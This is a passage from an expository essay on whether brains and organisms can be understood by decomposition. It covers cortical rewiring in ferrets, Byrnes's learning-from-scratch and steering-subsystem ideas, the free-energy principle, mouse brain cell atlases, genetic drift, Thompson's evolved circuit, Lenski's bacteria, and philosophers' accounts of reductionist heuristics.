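So the new input had changed the wiring within the cortex as well as the responses of single cells. But the map was less orderly than the one in visual cortex, with larger patches and a quarter of the pinwheel density. The original tissue may limit how much the input can change it. The difference could also come from the input, since most of the fibres reaching the auditory pathway were of a different type from those that normally supply visual cortex.

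Researchers in the same laboratory then tested whether the ferrets could see with the rewired cortex, as Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) describes. They rewired one side of the brain and left the other intact. They trained the ferrets to go one way when a light reached the intact side and the other way when they heard a sound. Then they showed a light in a part of the visual field that only the rewired pathway could detect. The ferrets went the way they had been trained to go for light. They could also tell coarse striped patterns from finer ones through this pathway, but their vision was less sharp than normal.

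Mind Hacks concludes that the animals experienced the light as visual, but the evidence shows only that they classed it with lights and not with sounds. The experiment is strong but narrow support for a common algorithm. It shows that one sensory area can take on much of the work of another if the change happens very early in life, but not that areas involved in planning or language work the same way, or that the adult cortex could be as flexible.

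### Learning from scratch

In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015), Jacob Cannell cites the ferrets as evidence that one general learning system produces nearly all of the mind's abilities. He proposes that the genome supplies the learning and reward machinery, a rough initial layout and a small library of simple circuits, and that experience supplies the rest. Cannell contrasts this with evolved modularity, the view of many evolutionary psychologists that the mind consists of innate programs for tasks such as recognising faces and choosing mates.

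Cannell admits that the same cortical areas appear in the same places in every individual, which seems to favour the other side. Advocates of learning can answer that the main pathways into the cortex are innate, so similar inputs reach similar places. Cannell also points to artificial neural networks, in which simple learning procedures have produced many different abilities. This shows that such a system is possible, but not that the brain works this way.

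Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, gives a more careful version in *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (revised 2026). By his definition, a part of the brain learns from scratch if its outputs are at first no more useful to the animal than chance, and become useful only through learning. He thinks this describes the cortex and the striatum beneath it, which together make up about 80% of the human brain's volume, and the cerebellum, which makes up another 10%. The main exceptions are the brainstem and the hypothalamus, a small region that regulates hunger, temperature and other bodily needs.

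Learning from scratch is a different claim from cortical uniformity. As Byrnes points out, 50,000 parts of the cortex could use 50,000 different learning algorithms and all still learn from scratch. But if the cortex uses one algorithm everywhere, learning is the obvious explanation for why its areas do such different things. Byrnes believes in uniformity too, despite known differences in the number of layers, the shapes of cells and the connections between areas, partly because three-layered cortex grades smoothly into six-layered cortex. A series of working intermediates is unlikely between two unrelated algorithms, but possible if both kinds of cortex run one algorithm with different settings.

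Byrnes makes a more specific argument, based on random wiring. The cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, tiny neurons that combine incoming signals in many different ways. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte, or eight billion bits. That is less than one bit for every six granule cells, so the genome can't list their connections one by one. A short rule could still generate a regular wiring pattern, but genetically identical fruit flies have different connections in a similar structure, the mushroom body. If each cell combines a random set of signals, the genome can't specify in advance what to do with the results, so the cells that receive them have to learn.

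The theory implies that the cortex contributes nothing useful until it has learned, so evidence from newborns could test it. Byrnes cites a 2023 review by Blumberg and Adolph that found no cortical control of eye, face, head or limb movements at birth. But he acknowledges that this kind of evidence is hard to interpret, because a three-month-old has already been awake for about four million seconds and some learning may happen in the womb. His confidence comes mostly from having assumed the theory for years and found good explanations for many facts about the brain. This reasoning has the same weakness as a textbook of well-understood circuits, because successes are easier to notice than facts nobody has tried to explain.

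A post on the blog Overcoming Bias draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same flexibility. It suggests that human intelligence is general because evolution accumulated a very large set of mental modules, which the brain can connect in many ways. On this account, people recover from brain damage by finding new combinations of the remaining modules. This explains recovery about as well as a general learning algorithm does, but it is less able to explain why the ferrets' auditory cortex developed an orientation map, which that cortex does not normally have.

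Even if Byrnes is right, a complete account of how the cortex learns would not be enough to understand a particular adult's brain. He expects the learning algorithm to be far simpler than what it produces, because the product includes everything the person has learned.

### Why a learning brain needs innate circuits

A learning system needs something to determine what counts as success. In *Two subsystems* (revised 2026), Byrnes assigns this job to the brainstem and hypothalamus, which he calls the steering subsystem. It sends rewards and other training signals to the parts of the brain that learn, so a squirrel learns to bury nuts and a human learns to seek status even though their cortices work roughly the same way. It also controls innate reactions directly.

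He compares its contents to "business logic", the programmer's term for code that carries out specific practical requirements, such as which form to attach to a California tax return. An animal's equivalents include rules for vomiting, getting goosebumps when cold and suppressing fertility when underfed. These circuits can change with experience, but in limited ways. One circuit in the mouse hypothalamus makes the mouse more aggressive after it wins several fights.

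The division explains why mammals have two visual systems. A dark shape expanding overhead often means that a bird is attacking, and mice have an innate circuit that makes them run. If the visual cortex learns from scratch, the cells that come to represent expanding dark shapes would differ from one mouse to the next, so the genome could not specify which cells to connect to the escape circuit. A separate, innate detector in the brainstem solves this problem. Byrnes therefore argues that an engineer would include both systems, whereas the neuroscientist David Linden had cited the duplication as an example of evolution's clumsy design.

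Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience*, which supports Byrnes, concedes that his theory is "far from validated in its details". The hardest detail is how innate circuits respond to things a person has to learn about. For example, someone can feel ashamed in front of a respected colleague, although no innate circuit can represent colleagues. Byrnes proposes that some circuits learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do, which links learned concepts to innate reactions. He thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of these circuits. Nobody has yet shown that they exist in the form he describes.

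### The free-energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has proposed that everything an organism does tends to reduce a quantity called variational free energy. This single rule, the free-energy principle, would cover learning, perception and innate drives.

Suppose that an animal makes an observation o, which has a hidden cause s. Let p(o, s) be the probability, under the animal's internal model of the world, that this cause and this observation occur together. Let q(s) be the probability that the animal currently assigns to each cause. The free energy, added up over all the possible causes, is:

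F = Σ q(s) ln [q(s) / p(o, s)]

This is the sum of two terms. The first is the surprise, −ln p(o), which is large when the observation is improbable under the model. The second measures how far q is from the best estimate the model allows, and is zero when q matches that estimate. So F is never smaller than the surprise.

A mouse hears a rustle in the grass. In its model, a cat is nearby 10% of the time, and otherwise there is only wind. The grass rustles with probability 0.9 if there is a cat and 0.2 if there is only wind. The probability of a rustle is therefore 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27, which gives a surprise of 1.31. If the mouse still puts the chance of a cat at 10% after hearing the rustle, F is 1.46. If it raises its estimate to one in three, the correct value, F falls to 1.31. In this framework, perception means improving the estimate, and learning means improving the model.

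An animal can reduce free energy by acting to change what it observes. Friston argues that an organism can survive only by staying within a narrow range of conditions, so its model must give a high probability to observations within that range. For a mouse, being too cold is an improbable observation, which it can change by shivering or moving somewhere warmer.

Critics object that the safest way for an animal to avoid surprises would be to sit in a dark, silent room until it starved. Friston, Thornton and Clark replied in 2012 that animals like us expect to move around and eat, so a dark room would be very surprising. This answers the objection, but it also shows how little the principle rules out, because a theorist can see what an animal does and then choose a model that makes it the right thing to do. If a mouse's model gives darkness a probability of 0.9, staying in the dark carries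 a surprise of only 0.1. If the probability is 0.1, the surprise is 2.3 and the mouse should leave.

Friston accepts that nobody can falsify the free-energy principle, and compares it to the principle of least action in physics. That principle also predicts nothing until a physicist specifies the system, but physicists find it extremely useful. The comparison is partly fair, but physicists can measure masses and forces independently, and the same short expressions work for a huge range of systems. If every species needs its own model, with its own expectations about food, temperature and company, most of the explanation is in those models rather than in the short rule.

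Defenders also say that specific theories built on the principle are testable. One is predictive coding, in which higher areas of the cortex send predictions to lower ones and receive the errors in return. An experiment could refute predictive coding without refuting the principle. Isomura and colleagues tested the principle more directly in 2023, using rat neurons in a dish. They stimulated the neurons with mixtures of two hidden signals, and some of the neurons came to respond selectively to one signal or the other. The team fitted a model based on free energy to early recordings and used it to predict how the network's connections would change later.

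This prediction could have failed. However, Isomura and Friston had already shown, with a colleague, that a broad class of standard neural networks behaves as if it were minimising free energy. The experiment therefore supports that class of model for small networks in a dish. It does not show that free energy explains such networks better than other descriptions would, or that a similar account works for a whole animal.

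### Where the different kinds of neuron are

If the cortex owes its abilities to repeating one basic circuit, it should have many neurons but relatively few types. But Chen and Macosko recount that researchers who had found dozens of neuron types in the retina expected at least as much variety in the cortex, and one estimated that it might have as many as 1,000 types.

Several teams have now catalogued the cells of the entire mouse brain by measuring which genes are active in each. *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain* (Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues, 2023) analysed 4.4 million cell nuclei from 92 locations. The researchers kept dividing the cells into groups as long as at least three marker genes separated one group from another. This gave 4,998 groups, 97% of them neurons. *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types* (Yao and colleagues, 2023)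 found 5,205 groups of neurons.

Cell types were most varied outside the regions that hold most of the neurons. Langlieb and colleagues counted how many types made up 95% of the cells they had mapped in each region. The midbrain had the most, followed by the hypothalamus and then the pons and medulla, which are parts of the brainstem. Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Molecularly defined and spatially resolved cell atlas of the whole mouse brain*, found that among major regions, the ratio of neurons to other cells is highest in the cerebellum and lowest in the hindbrain. Yet the hindbrain has a great many cell types, while the cerebellar cortex consists largely of copies of a few.

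Chen and Macosko explain this with Byrnes's division. A structure that learns can improve by adding copies of the same circuit, because more copies can store and process more information. Their example is the human cortex, which has doubled in size relative to the chimpanzee's in about six million years, largely because the cells that produce cortical neurons divided more. Innate behaviours, however, each need their own inputs, outputs and timing, and therefore, they argue, their own types of cell. Swallowing, for example, requires an animal to contract dozens of muscles in the right order while keeping food out of its airway, and extra copies of that circuit would not help it vomit or keep warm.

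They describe the difference as a power law, with the number of types proportional to N^a, where N is the number of neurons. They report that a is below 1 in the learning regions and above 1 in the steering regions. Doubling the neurons would increase the number of types by about 15% if a were 0.2, but would multiply it by 2.3 if a were 1.2, leaving fewer cells per type on average.

This supports a mixed picture of the brain, but it isn't independent support for Byrnes. Chen and Macosko, who had both worked on the atlas by Langlieb and colleagues, credit him with inspiring their framework and thank him for help with the writing. The atlas data came before the framework and don't depend on the idea of steering, but Chen and Macosko's interpretation of the data is less secure. Groups based on gene activity don't necessarily match groups based on function, and some of the variety in the brainstem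 may reflect where cells arose in the embryo. But the genes that best distinguished the groups included far more neuropeptide genes than expected. Neurons use neuropeptides as signals, so at least some of the variety probably affects what the cells do.

A short list of cell types does not prove that the cortex uses one algorithm, since the same components can form different circuits. The atlases do show that the regularity of the cortex and cerebellum does not extend to the whole brain. Chen and Macosko doubt that neuroscientists can rely on shared circuit principles in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and recommend working through all of the thousands of specialised cell types there.

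## The case that evolution leaves no simple plan to find

If the hypothalamus and brainstem share few circuit principles, critics of systems-level reductionism can question whether there was ever good reason to expect such principles. Engineers divide machines into parts because people have to understand them to design, test and repair them. Evolution is a partly random, unplanned search that keeps whatever works, whether or not anyone can understand the result. Organisms may still have recognisable parts and simple rules, but this process doesn't guarantee them.

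### Chance and selection

Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, list four basic processes of evolution. Mutation and recombination, which puts existing genes into new combinations, produce variation. Natural selection and genetic drift determine which variants last. Drift is random change in gene frequencies and is strongest in small populations.

All of these except selection happen by chance. A mutation has a physical cause, such as ultraviolet light hitting DNA, but it doesn't occur because the organism needs it. Selection is systematic, so an organism isn't simply an accident. The critics' case depends on how much of the organism selection controls.

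The geneticist Motoo Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, showed how to calculate this. Biologists call a mutation fixed once it has replaced every other version of the gene in the population. Suppose there are N individuals with two copies of each gene, and a mutation appears in one copy. If it changes its carriers' reproductive success by a fraction s, its chance of eventually being fixed is:

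U = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−4Ns))

For a mutation with no effect, s approaches zero, the top of the fraction approaches 2s and the bottom approaches 4Ns. The chance is therefore 1/(2N), the mutation's initial share of all the copies. In a population of 10,000, that is 0.00005. Mutations that do have an effect compare as follows:

| Size of effect (s) | Chance of fixation if helpful | Chance of fixation if harmful | Ratio |
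|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.000061 | 0.000041 | 1.5 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.000004 | 55 |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | about 10^(−20) | over 10^17 |

Selection reliably keeps out a mutation that lowers fitness by one part in a thousand. But when the effect is one part in 100,000, a helpful mutation is only 1.5 times as likely as a harmful one to spread to the whole population. If harmful mutations of this size arise more than 1.5 times as often as helpful ones, which seems likely, more harmful mutations than helpful ones will spread this way. Chance also eliminates most helpful mutations, including 998 out of 1,000 of those that raise fitness by one part in a thousand.

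The result depends heavily on the effective population size, N, which measures the strength of drift and is often much smaller than a head count. If N is 10 million, a mutation with a benefit of 0.00001 is 400 times as likely to be fixed as one with no effect, and an equally harmful one has practically no chance. *Diversity and metabolic energy in bacteria* explains that, as a rule of thumb, selection works only on effects larger than about 1/N. *Evolutionary scaling of maximum growth rate with organism size* estimates N at around 10 million for two yeasts and 90 to 280 million for some other single-celled organisms. Geneticists often use 10,000 for the ancestors of modern humans.

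The biologist Michael Lynch calls this limit the drift barrier and has used it to explain why organisms don't copy their DNA more accurately. A gene variant that causes extra mutations does some harm, but according to *The Evolutionary Interplay of Somatic and Germline Mutation Rates*, selection against the variant reflects only about one generation's worth of that harm, because recombination then separates it from most of the mutations it caused. In a small population, this selection can be too weak to remove the variant. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type in an animal species?* reports that mutation rates per generation are indeed 100 to 1,000 times higher in vertebrates than in single-celled organisms with huge populations. It is less clear whether the drift barrier explains the differences among vertebrates.

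The barrier also limits how much first principles such as efficient coding can explain. Selection can bring a neuron close to the best possible design, but it can't correct errors that have too little effect on reproductive success. A thousand errors that each reduce reproductive success by 0.001% would together reduce it by about 1%. Mutations with no effect on reproduction can also change how a system works internally, and some may make its parts depend on one another without any benefit.

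### Searching without foresight

Useful mutations also spread slowly. In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) estimates that a mutation takes 2 ln(N)/s generations to spread through a whole population, where N is the population size and s is the mutation's reproductive advantage. A mutation with an unusually large advantage of 3% would take 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, and it would have only a 6% chance of spreading that far.

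Interdependent genes are even harder for evolution to establish. In Yudkowsky's example, gene B gives a 5% advantage, but only to organisms that also have gene A. While 1% of the population has A, the average advantage of B is 0.05%, and its chance of fixation is 0.1%. So B probably won't spread through the population until A is common. A programmer can write a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, because people can design a part to work with another that doesn't exist yet.

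The absence of a plan doesn't settle whether organisms are modular, because it supports both sides of the argument. If every new gene has to work with the genes already present, we would expect organisms to become tangled. But a process that can't coordinate many changes also gains the most from parts it can improve one at a time, as Simon illustrated with the safe whose dials click when set correctly.

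### Tinkering and spandrels

In 1977 the biologist François Jacob compared evolution to a tinkerer, who makes something useful from whatever is lying around, rather than an engineer, who starts with a plan and obtains suitable materials. Yudkowsky gives an example in *The Wonder of Evolution* (2007). The way a squirrel's body moves through the air slightly affects how far it can jump, and in flying squirrels that small effect has developed into the ability to glide.

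In the mammalian ear, tiny bones carry vibrations from the eardrum to the inner ear. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (Bird and Layzell) notes that these bones evolved from the jaw bones of amphibians and reptiles, which had earlier been gill arches in fish. An engineer would be unlikely to start an ear from part of a jaw, but evolution could only modify what the animals already had.

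Nobody could have derived the arrangement of the ear bones from the physics of sound. However, the bones are easy to identify and have a clear function, so evolutionary tinkering can produce parts that people understand well. Tinkering is therefore a stronger argument against predicting organisms from general rules than against studying them part by part.

Two years after Jacob's essay, the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin attacked the assumption that every part of an organism has a purpose. Their example was St Mark's Basilica in Venice, whose domes rest on rounded arches. Setting a dome on arches creates tapering triangular spaces between them, which they called spandrels. The mosaics in these spaces fit so well that a visitor might think the architects wanted triangles to decorate. Gould and Lewontin complained that biologists divide organisms into traits and then invent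 a use for each. The human chin, for example, may simply result from the way different parts of the jaw grow.

Asking what a spandrel is for will mislead a biologist, but there may be a simple explanation of how the structure produces it. Anyone who understands domes and arches can work out where the spandrels will be. Spandrels are therefore evidence against the claim that each part has its own function, but much weaker evidence against the claim that organisms have a structure we can understand.

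### A chip that nobody designed

Computer scientists can run an unplanned search and inspect what it produces. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip, on which software sets what each small logic cell does and how it connects to its neighbours. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by producing a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It could use a 10 × 10 corner of the chip and had no clock. Without a clock, the task was difficult because a signal passes through a cell in under 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts more than 200,000 times as long.

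Thompson described each possible circuit with a string of 1,800 bits and started with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each one onto the real chip, played ten half-second tones, and scored how much the average output differed between the two frequencies. Higher-scoring circuits were more likely to become parents of the next 50, which combined their parents' bits and had a few random changes. None of the original circuits could distinguish the two frequencies. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit did so without visible errors.

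To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held as many cell outputs constant as he could without affecting performance. The working circuit needed only 32 cells. Some of these had no connected path to the circuit's output, yet the circuit performed worse when their outputs were held constant. In one case it performed much worse, even though that cell's output was not connected to anything. Thompson suspected that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic effects, neither of which appears in a wiring diagram.

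The circuit also depended on its surroundings. It worked perfectly over the 10°C range in which it had evolved, but made brief errors when the chip was hotter or colder. When Thompson moved the final population to another part of the same chip, the score of the previously best circuit fell by about 7%. Another hundred generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

Thompson explains that human designers break a system into parts and restrict how the parts interact, because otherwise they couldn't work out what it would do. His procedure tested only how the whole system behaved, so these restrictions were unnecessary. This is good evidence that selection for performance can produce a working device whose diagram omits some of the causes of its behaviour.

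Thompson's experiment is weaker evidence about organisms, which have to work in varied conditions and with different combinations of genes. A mechanism that depends on the exact properties of one patch of material would be unlikely to survive such variation. Thompson expected that testing each circuit on about ten chips at different temperatures would produce more reliable circuits, though they would not necessarily be easier to understand.

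The engineer in Wentworth's story refused to analyse an evolved circuit, but later work on Thompson's chip made considerable progress. Engineers divided the circuit into three sections and explained how two of them turned a brief difference in the first into a steady output. They found that the unconnected cells lay along the paths of important signals and affected their timing. Even this circuit could therefore be partly decomposed, though the engineers could not identify the physical effect by which the first section registered the length of a pulse.

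### Weak interactions that depend on context

The biologist Robert Dorit argues in *The Humpty-Dumpty Problem* (American Scientist, 2011) that many influences in living things are hard to trace. A good clockmaker, he says, could assemble an unfamiliar clock from its parts because each gear fits only a few others. Organisms have vastly more parts, which form a large web of weak interactions whose effects depend on what else is happening. For example, a protein that binds to a stretch of DNA can have opposite effects depending on which other proteins are nearby.

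Near-decomposability requires weak interactions, but there may be so many that their combined effect is large. In Simon's building, the wall between rooms conducted heat 1% as well as the partition between cubicles in the same room. A cubicle with such walls to 100 other rooms would therefore exchange as much heat with those rooms, per degree of temperature difference, as with the cubicle next to it.

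Interactions that depend on context cause a different problem. Simon's table gives each pair of cubicles one fixed number, but no single number can describe the effect of a protein that activates a gene when some molecules are present and represses it when others are. A biologist who studied the protein and gene in isolation would measure a real effect that might not occur in the cell.

Dorit also lists questions that research on parts has left unanswered, such as how a genome produces an organism. These are less persuasive, because biologists might just need more time. He calls modularity and redundancy inherent features of every level of biological organisation, and considers reductionism a phenomenally successful research strategy. But he disputes the belief that knowing the parts is enough to know how they go together.

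### Twelve populations of bacteria

An experiment on evolving bacteria has measured how much the effect of one mutation can depend on others. In 1988 Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of *E. coli* from a single ancestor, and researchers have moved a sample of each to fresh liquid every day since. The liquid contains a little glucose, which the bacteria live on, and about twelve times as many molecules of citrate. *E. coli* normally can't use citrate when oxygen is present.

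After about 31,000 generations, bacteria in one of twelve populations began to grow on citrate. Blount and colleagues report that none of the other eleven had done so after more than 65,000. Either the change required only one extremely rare mutation that could have happened at any time, or earlier mutations had prepared the way. The researchers had frozen samples every 500 generations, so they could restart evolution from 16 points in the population's past. In thousands of replays, citrate use evolved again only in bacteria from generation 20,000 or later. This is evidence of contingency, meaning that the outcome depended on a history that could have gone differently.

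The crucial mutation duplicated a stretch of DNA and placed a copy of *citT*, the gene for a protein that imports citrate, next to a switch that is on when oxygen is present. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment is contingent on maintaining adaptive potential*, added an equivalent change to bacteria from different stages of the experiment:

| Bacteria | Effect on competitive fitness |
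|---|---|
| The original ancestor | about +1%, barely measurable |
| 23 later strains | harmful in 11, by more than 20% in five of them |
| The strain in which citrate use evolved | about +2% |

So the same change could be slightly helpful or very harmful, depending on the bacterium's other genes. It was probably useful at the start, but bacteria with it would have lost out to competitors with better mutations for using glucose. *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* found that an earlier mutation, which improved growth on a different food, acetate, helped save the first citrate users from extinction.

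Historical contingency matters for modularity as well as prediction. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* points out that if every mutation had the same effect regardless of the others, earlier mutations could not determine which later ones were useful. This kind of contingency therefore requires epistasis, where the effect of one mutation depends on others. In terms of Simon's safe, turning some dials changed the correct setting of another.

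Researchers dispute how exceptional the result was. Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, selected directly for citrate use and obtained it much faster. The change required two genes, *citT* and *dctA*, which were also important in Lenski's population. The long wait in Lenski's experiment therefore had a lot to do with its conditions, under which bacteria could prosper by getting better at using glucose. This makes citrate use look less like a historical fluke, but it doesn't affect the measurements by Leon and colleagues.

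The innovation is also easy to understand in retrospect, because a gene for importing citrate acquired a switch that was on at the right time. Biologists could not have predicted which population would make this change or when, but they had little trouble recognising the parts involved.

### What convergent evolution shows

Gould made contingency famous with a thought experiment in *Wonderful Life* (1989). He argued that if someone could rewind the history of life and play it again, the living world would turn out utterly different. Opponents reply with convergent evolution, in which separate lineages arrive at similar solutions. *Evolution: like any other science it is predictable* gives the example of the rotating motors that bacteria and archaea (another group of single-celled organisms) evolved independently for swimming.

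Laboratory experiments partly support this reply. All twelve of Lenski's bacterial populations evolved faster growth and larger cells. In another experiment, researchers took bacteria from each population after 2,000 generations and grew them on maltose, a different sugar. Fitness varied greatly between the populations at first but became much more similar within 1,000 generations.

But organisms that perform equally well don't necessarily work the same way inside. Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 evolution experiments and found that populations usually differed more in their traits than in their overall fitness, and more still in their genes. In Lenski's populations, helpful mutations often affected the same genes but rarely made the same change to the DNA. Populations that did about equally well on glucose could differ considerably in how well they did on other foods. *Genotypic but not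 phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution* reports that viruses' history affected their genes but not their outward traits.

Larger organisms also solve the same problem with different parts. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur, both find grubs in dead wood and dig them out, the woodpecker with its beak and tongue and the aye-aye with its teeth and a long, thin finger. The swimming motors of bacteria and archaea also work differently. A flow of charged particles through the cell membrane turns the bacterial motor, while ATP, the cell's general-purpose fuel, powers the archaeal one.

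A systems-level reductionist therefore needs separate lineages to have converged on the same internal design. The feed-forward loops in *E. coli* and yeast are an example, as long as they didn't arise as a side effect of copying errors. So is integral feedback, if a system can't adapt exactly without it. In both cases, the argument is stronger if few other designs would have worked, because different histories should then lead to the same mechanism rather than a different one in each lineage.

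Shared ancestry is a simpler explanation for some convergence. Lenski's populations all began with the same genome, so it makes sense that many of the same genes changed. Blount and colleagues conclude that evolution is surprisingly repeatable among close relatives and becomes less so as lineages diverge. Biologists can often learn about humans by studying mice because the two species share ancestry, even if no general rule determines how a mammal has to work.

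## The case for taking systems apart as a fallible research strategy

A biologist can take an organism apart without first deciding whether evolution produces separable parts. Simon accepted reduction in principle but remained a holist in practice, and many philosophers of science have since defended a similar middle position. In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), Bechtel and Richardson treat decomposition and localization as heuristics, rules of thumb that often work but come with no guarantee. A researcher who assumes that a system has separable parts should revise or drop that assumption if the results are bad.

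Bechtel and Richardson describe how researchers typically revise their explanations. They begin by assuming that one part performs a whole activity. When that fails, they divide the activity among several parts, each with its own job. Sometimes this fails too, and they have to describe an integrated system, in which how each part works depends on what the others are doing.

### How biochemists explained fermentation

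Yeast cells turn sugar into alcohol and carbon dioxide, and in the late 19th century many biologists believed that only living cells could do this. Bechtel (1986), in *Building Interlevel Theories*, recounts how Eduard Buchner accidentally refuted them in 1897, when a yeast extract he had made fermented sugar without any living cells. Buchner concluded that the cell contained a single enzyme for fermentation, which he called zymase. (Enzymes are molecules, usually proteins, that speed up particular chemical reactions.) A few critics correctly replied that many enzymes must be involved, but they also believed that these enzymes formed part of a special living substance, and Buchner's supporters rejected both claims.

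Zymase soon turned out not to be enough for fermentation. Fermentation in the yeast juice slowed sharply within minutes, though adding phosphate sped it up again for a while. In 1906 Arthur Harden and William Young showed that it also needed a small heat-resistant substance, a coenzyme. Biochemists began to divide fermentation into a series of reactions. In the most popular scheme, which Neuberg and Kerb published in 1914, sugar split into two molecules of methylglyoxal, which became alcohol in further steps. The scheme was wrong, but it remained the standard account for about twenty years.

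The mistake came partly from a test that seemed sensible: biochemists assumed that any intermediate must ferment as fast as sugar. Harden and Young had found that the added phosphate became attached to sugar, but the resulting compound fermented very slowly in their juice, so they classed it as a by-product. It was actually an intermediate, and preparing the juice had destroyed enzymes needed to ferment it. Methylglyoxal failed the same test, even in living cells, but researchers excused the failure as an artefact of adding the substance from outside.

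Gustav Embden and Otto Meyerhof, who studied the closely related process in muscle, solved the problem by asking what the reactions were for. Embden knew that working muscle releases phosphoric acid, and in the early 1930s he proposed a pathway whose intermediates carry phosphate. Meyerhof and Karl Lohmann proposed that the phosphate passes to and from ATP, the cell's fuel.

By the end of the decade, biochemists understood that earlier reactions in the pathway depend on the products of later ones. A yeast cell uses two molecules of ATP to start breaking down a molecule of glucose and makes four in later steps. A reaction in the middle of the pathway uses NAD+, which the final reaction restores. If the final enzyme stops working, the middle reaction soon stops too, although its own enzyme is undamaged. Bechtel, in *Organization and Biological Mechanisms*, notes that biochemists still draw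 fermentation as a straight line from glucose to alcohol, with these connecting reactions off to the side.

The last of the three stages did not replace the second, because each enzyme still performs a specific reaction. Bechtel gives much of the credit to researchers who separated the cell into enzyme processes. He claims they could not have derived the organisation from the chemistry alone.

White (2016), in *Decomposing complexity*, argues that Bechtel and Richardson overstate the trouble that feedback causes. If each enzyme in a feedback loop responds to the concentrations around it in the same way in a test tube and in a cell, a biochemist can measure the enzymes separately and calculate how the loop behaves, however complex it is. For White, decomposition depends on whether the causal laws that govern a part in isolation still govern it in the whole. This seems to be a better criterion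 than the absence of loops, and researchers can test it by experiment. But White thinks these laws depend heavily on context in biochemical pathways, and that decomposition may often be unjustified there.

### When a whole is only the sum of its parts

People who object to taking systems apart often suspect that the next step is to declare the whole "nothing but" its parts. *Aggregativity* (Wimsatt, 1997) gives four conditions that a property of a system must meet before anyone can make that claim about it. The property must stay the same when someone rearranges the parts or swaps them for similar ones. Adding or removing parts must change only its amount. It must stay the same when someone takes the system apart in any way and puts it back together. The parts must contribute to it linearly, with no cooperation or interference between them.

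Mass passes all four. If a butcher returns less meat than the steer weighed, the owner should blame the butcher and not, as Wimsatt (2006), in *Reductionism and its heuristics*, puts it, "vanished emergent interactions". The gain of a chain of amplifiers, meaning the number by which the chain multiplies a signal, does less well. Take two amplifiers with gains of 10 and 2:

| Condition | Mass | Gain of the chain |
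|---|---|---|
| Swapping parts | met | met for weak signals |
| Changing their number | met | met |
| Taking apart and reassembling | met | fails if the amplifiers go back side by side, or if someone cuts through one of them |
| Linear combination | met | fails, since the gain is 20 and not 12 |

Engineers can remove the last failure by measuring gain in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which the two amplifiers' gains of 20 and 6 add up to the chain's 26. The first condition holds only within limits. Suppose the stronger amplifier can't put out more than 5 volts, while the other has a much higher limit. A signal of 0.1 volts becomes 2 volts in either order. A signal of 1 volt becomes 10 volts if the stronger amplifier comes first and 5 volts if it comes second. Someone who tested only weak signals would wrongly conclude that the order never matters.

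Wimsatt thinks this happens often in science. Very few properties meet all the conditions, but many come close for some ways of dividing a system under some circumstances. Those divisions are so convenient that researchers begin to treat the parts as natural units and forget that the divisions work only under those circumstances.

Ordinary mechanistic explanation makes a much weaker claim, that the parts *and their organisation* account for what the whole does. Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, gives the example of an electronic oscillator containing an inductor, a capacitor and a resistor. None of these oscillates alone, and the circuit works only if they are connected properly. Yet an engineer can calculate its frequency from the properties of the parts. With an inductance of one millihenry, a capacitance of one microfarad and little resistance, it is about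 5,000 cycles per second. The oscillation is therefore completely explained, even though it is emergent in the sense that it depends on how the parts are arranged.

Organisms may be harder to divide into parts than circuits are. Wimsatt borrows the biologist Richard Levins's distinction between composed systems, whose parts an engineer can fully specify in isolation, and evolved systems, whose subsystems developed together and may not be obviously separable. Several ways of dividing an evolved system may each be partly right.

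### Predictable mistakes

According to Wimsatt, the errors of a heuristic are systematic, so a researcher who understands how it works can predict where it will fail. To take a system apart, a researcher first separates it from its environment. Both are too complicated to study in full, so the researcher has to simplify something. Reductionists want to know how the internal parts interact, so they can't start by assuming that the system is uniform, which would leave nothing to analyse. They tend to simplify the environment instead, treating it as constant or random.

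In biology this bias affected the debate over group selection, the idea that natural selection can favour some groups of organisms over others. Theorists built models around genes and individuals and simplified everything above them. They commonly assumed that migrants from all the groups mix in a single pool before forming new groups. Wimsatt argues that this amounted to assuming that groups did not exist. Predictably, group selection had little effect in these models.

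Experimenters can make the same mistake by holding the environment steady, which hides any effect it has. They also tend to choose material that behaves predictably. Mendel worked with 7 of 22 characters in his peas, selecting ones that varied little with conditions. Wimsatt suspects that this accidentally excluded characters with strong epistasis.

Other biases concern the functions of parts. Researchers may wrongly infer a part's function from what happens when it is removed, like someone who concludes that spark plugs are "sputter suppressors" because an engine sputters without one. They may also stop looking once they have found one function, as when they overlooked haemoglobin's role in carrying nitric oxide because they already knew that it carried oxygen.

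A subtler danger is solving an easier problem and mistaking it for the original one. Heredity used to mean both how parents pass on traits and how those traits develop in the offspring. Early geneticists studied chromosomes and explained the passing on of traits in great detail, but said almost nothing about development. This was a reasonable division of labour as long as everyone remembered that development still had to be explained, though their critics considered the omission a scandal.

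Wimsatt's main remedy is to redraw the boundary of the system, repeat the analysis and compare the results. He also recommends modelling the same process one level up and one level down. Both checks are practical, but they require a researcher to look for problems in a model that seems to work.

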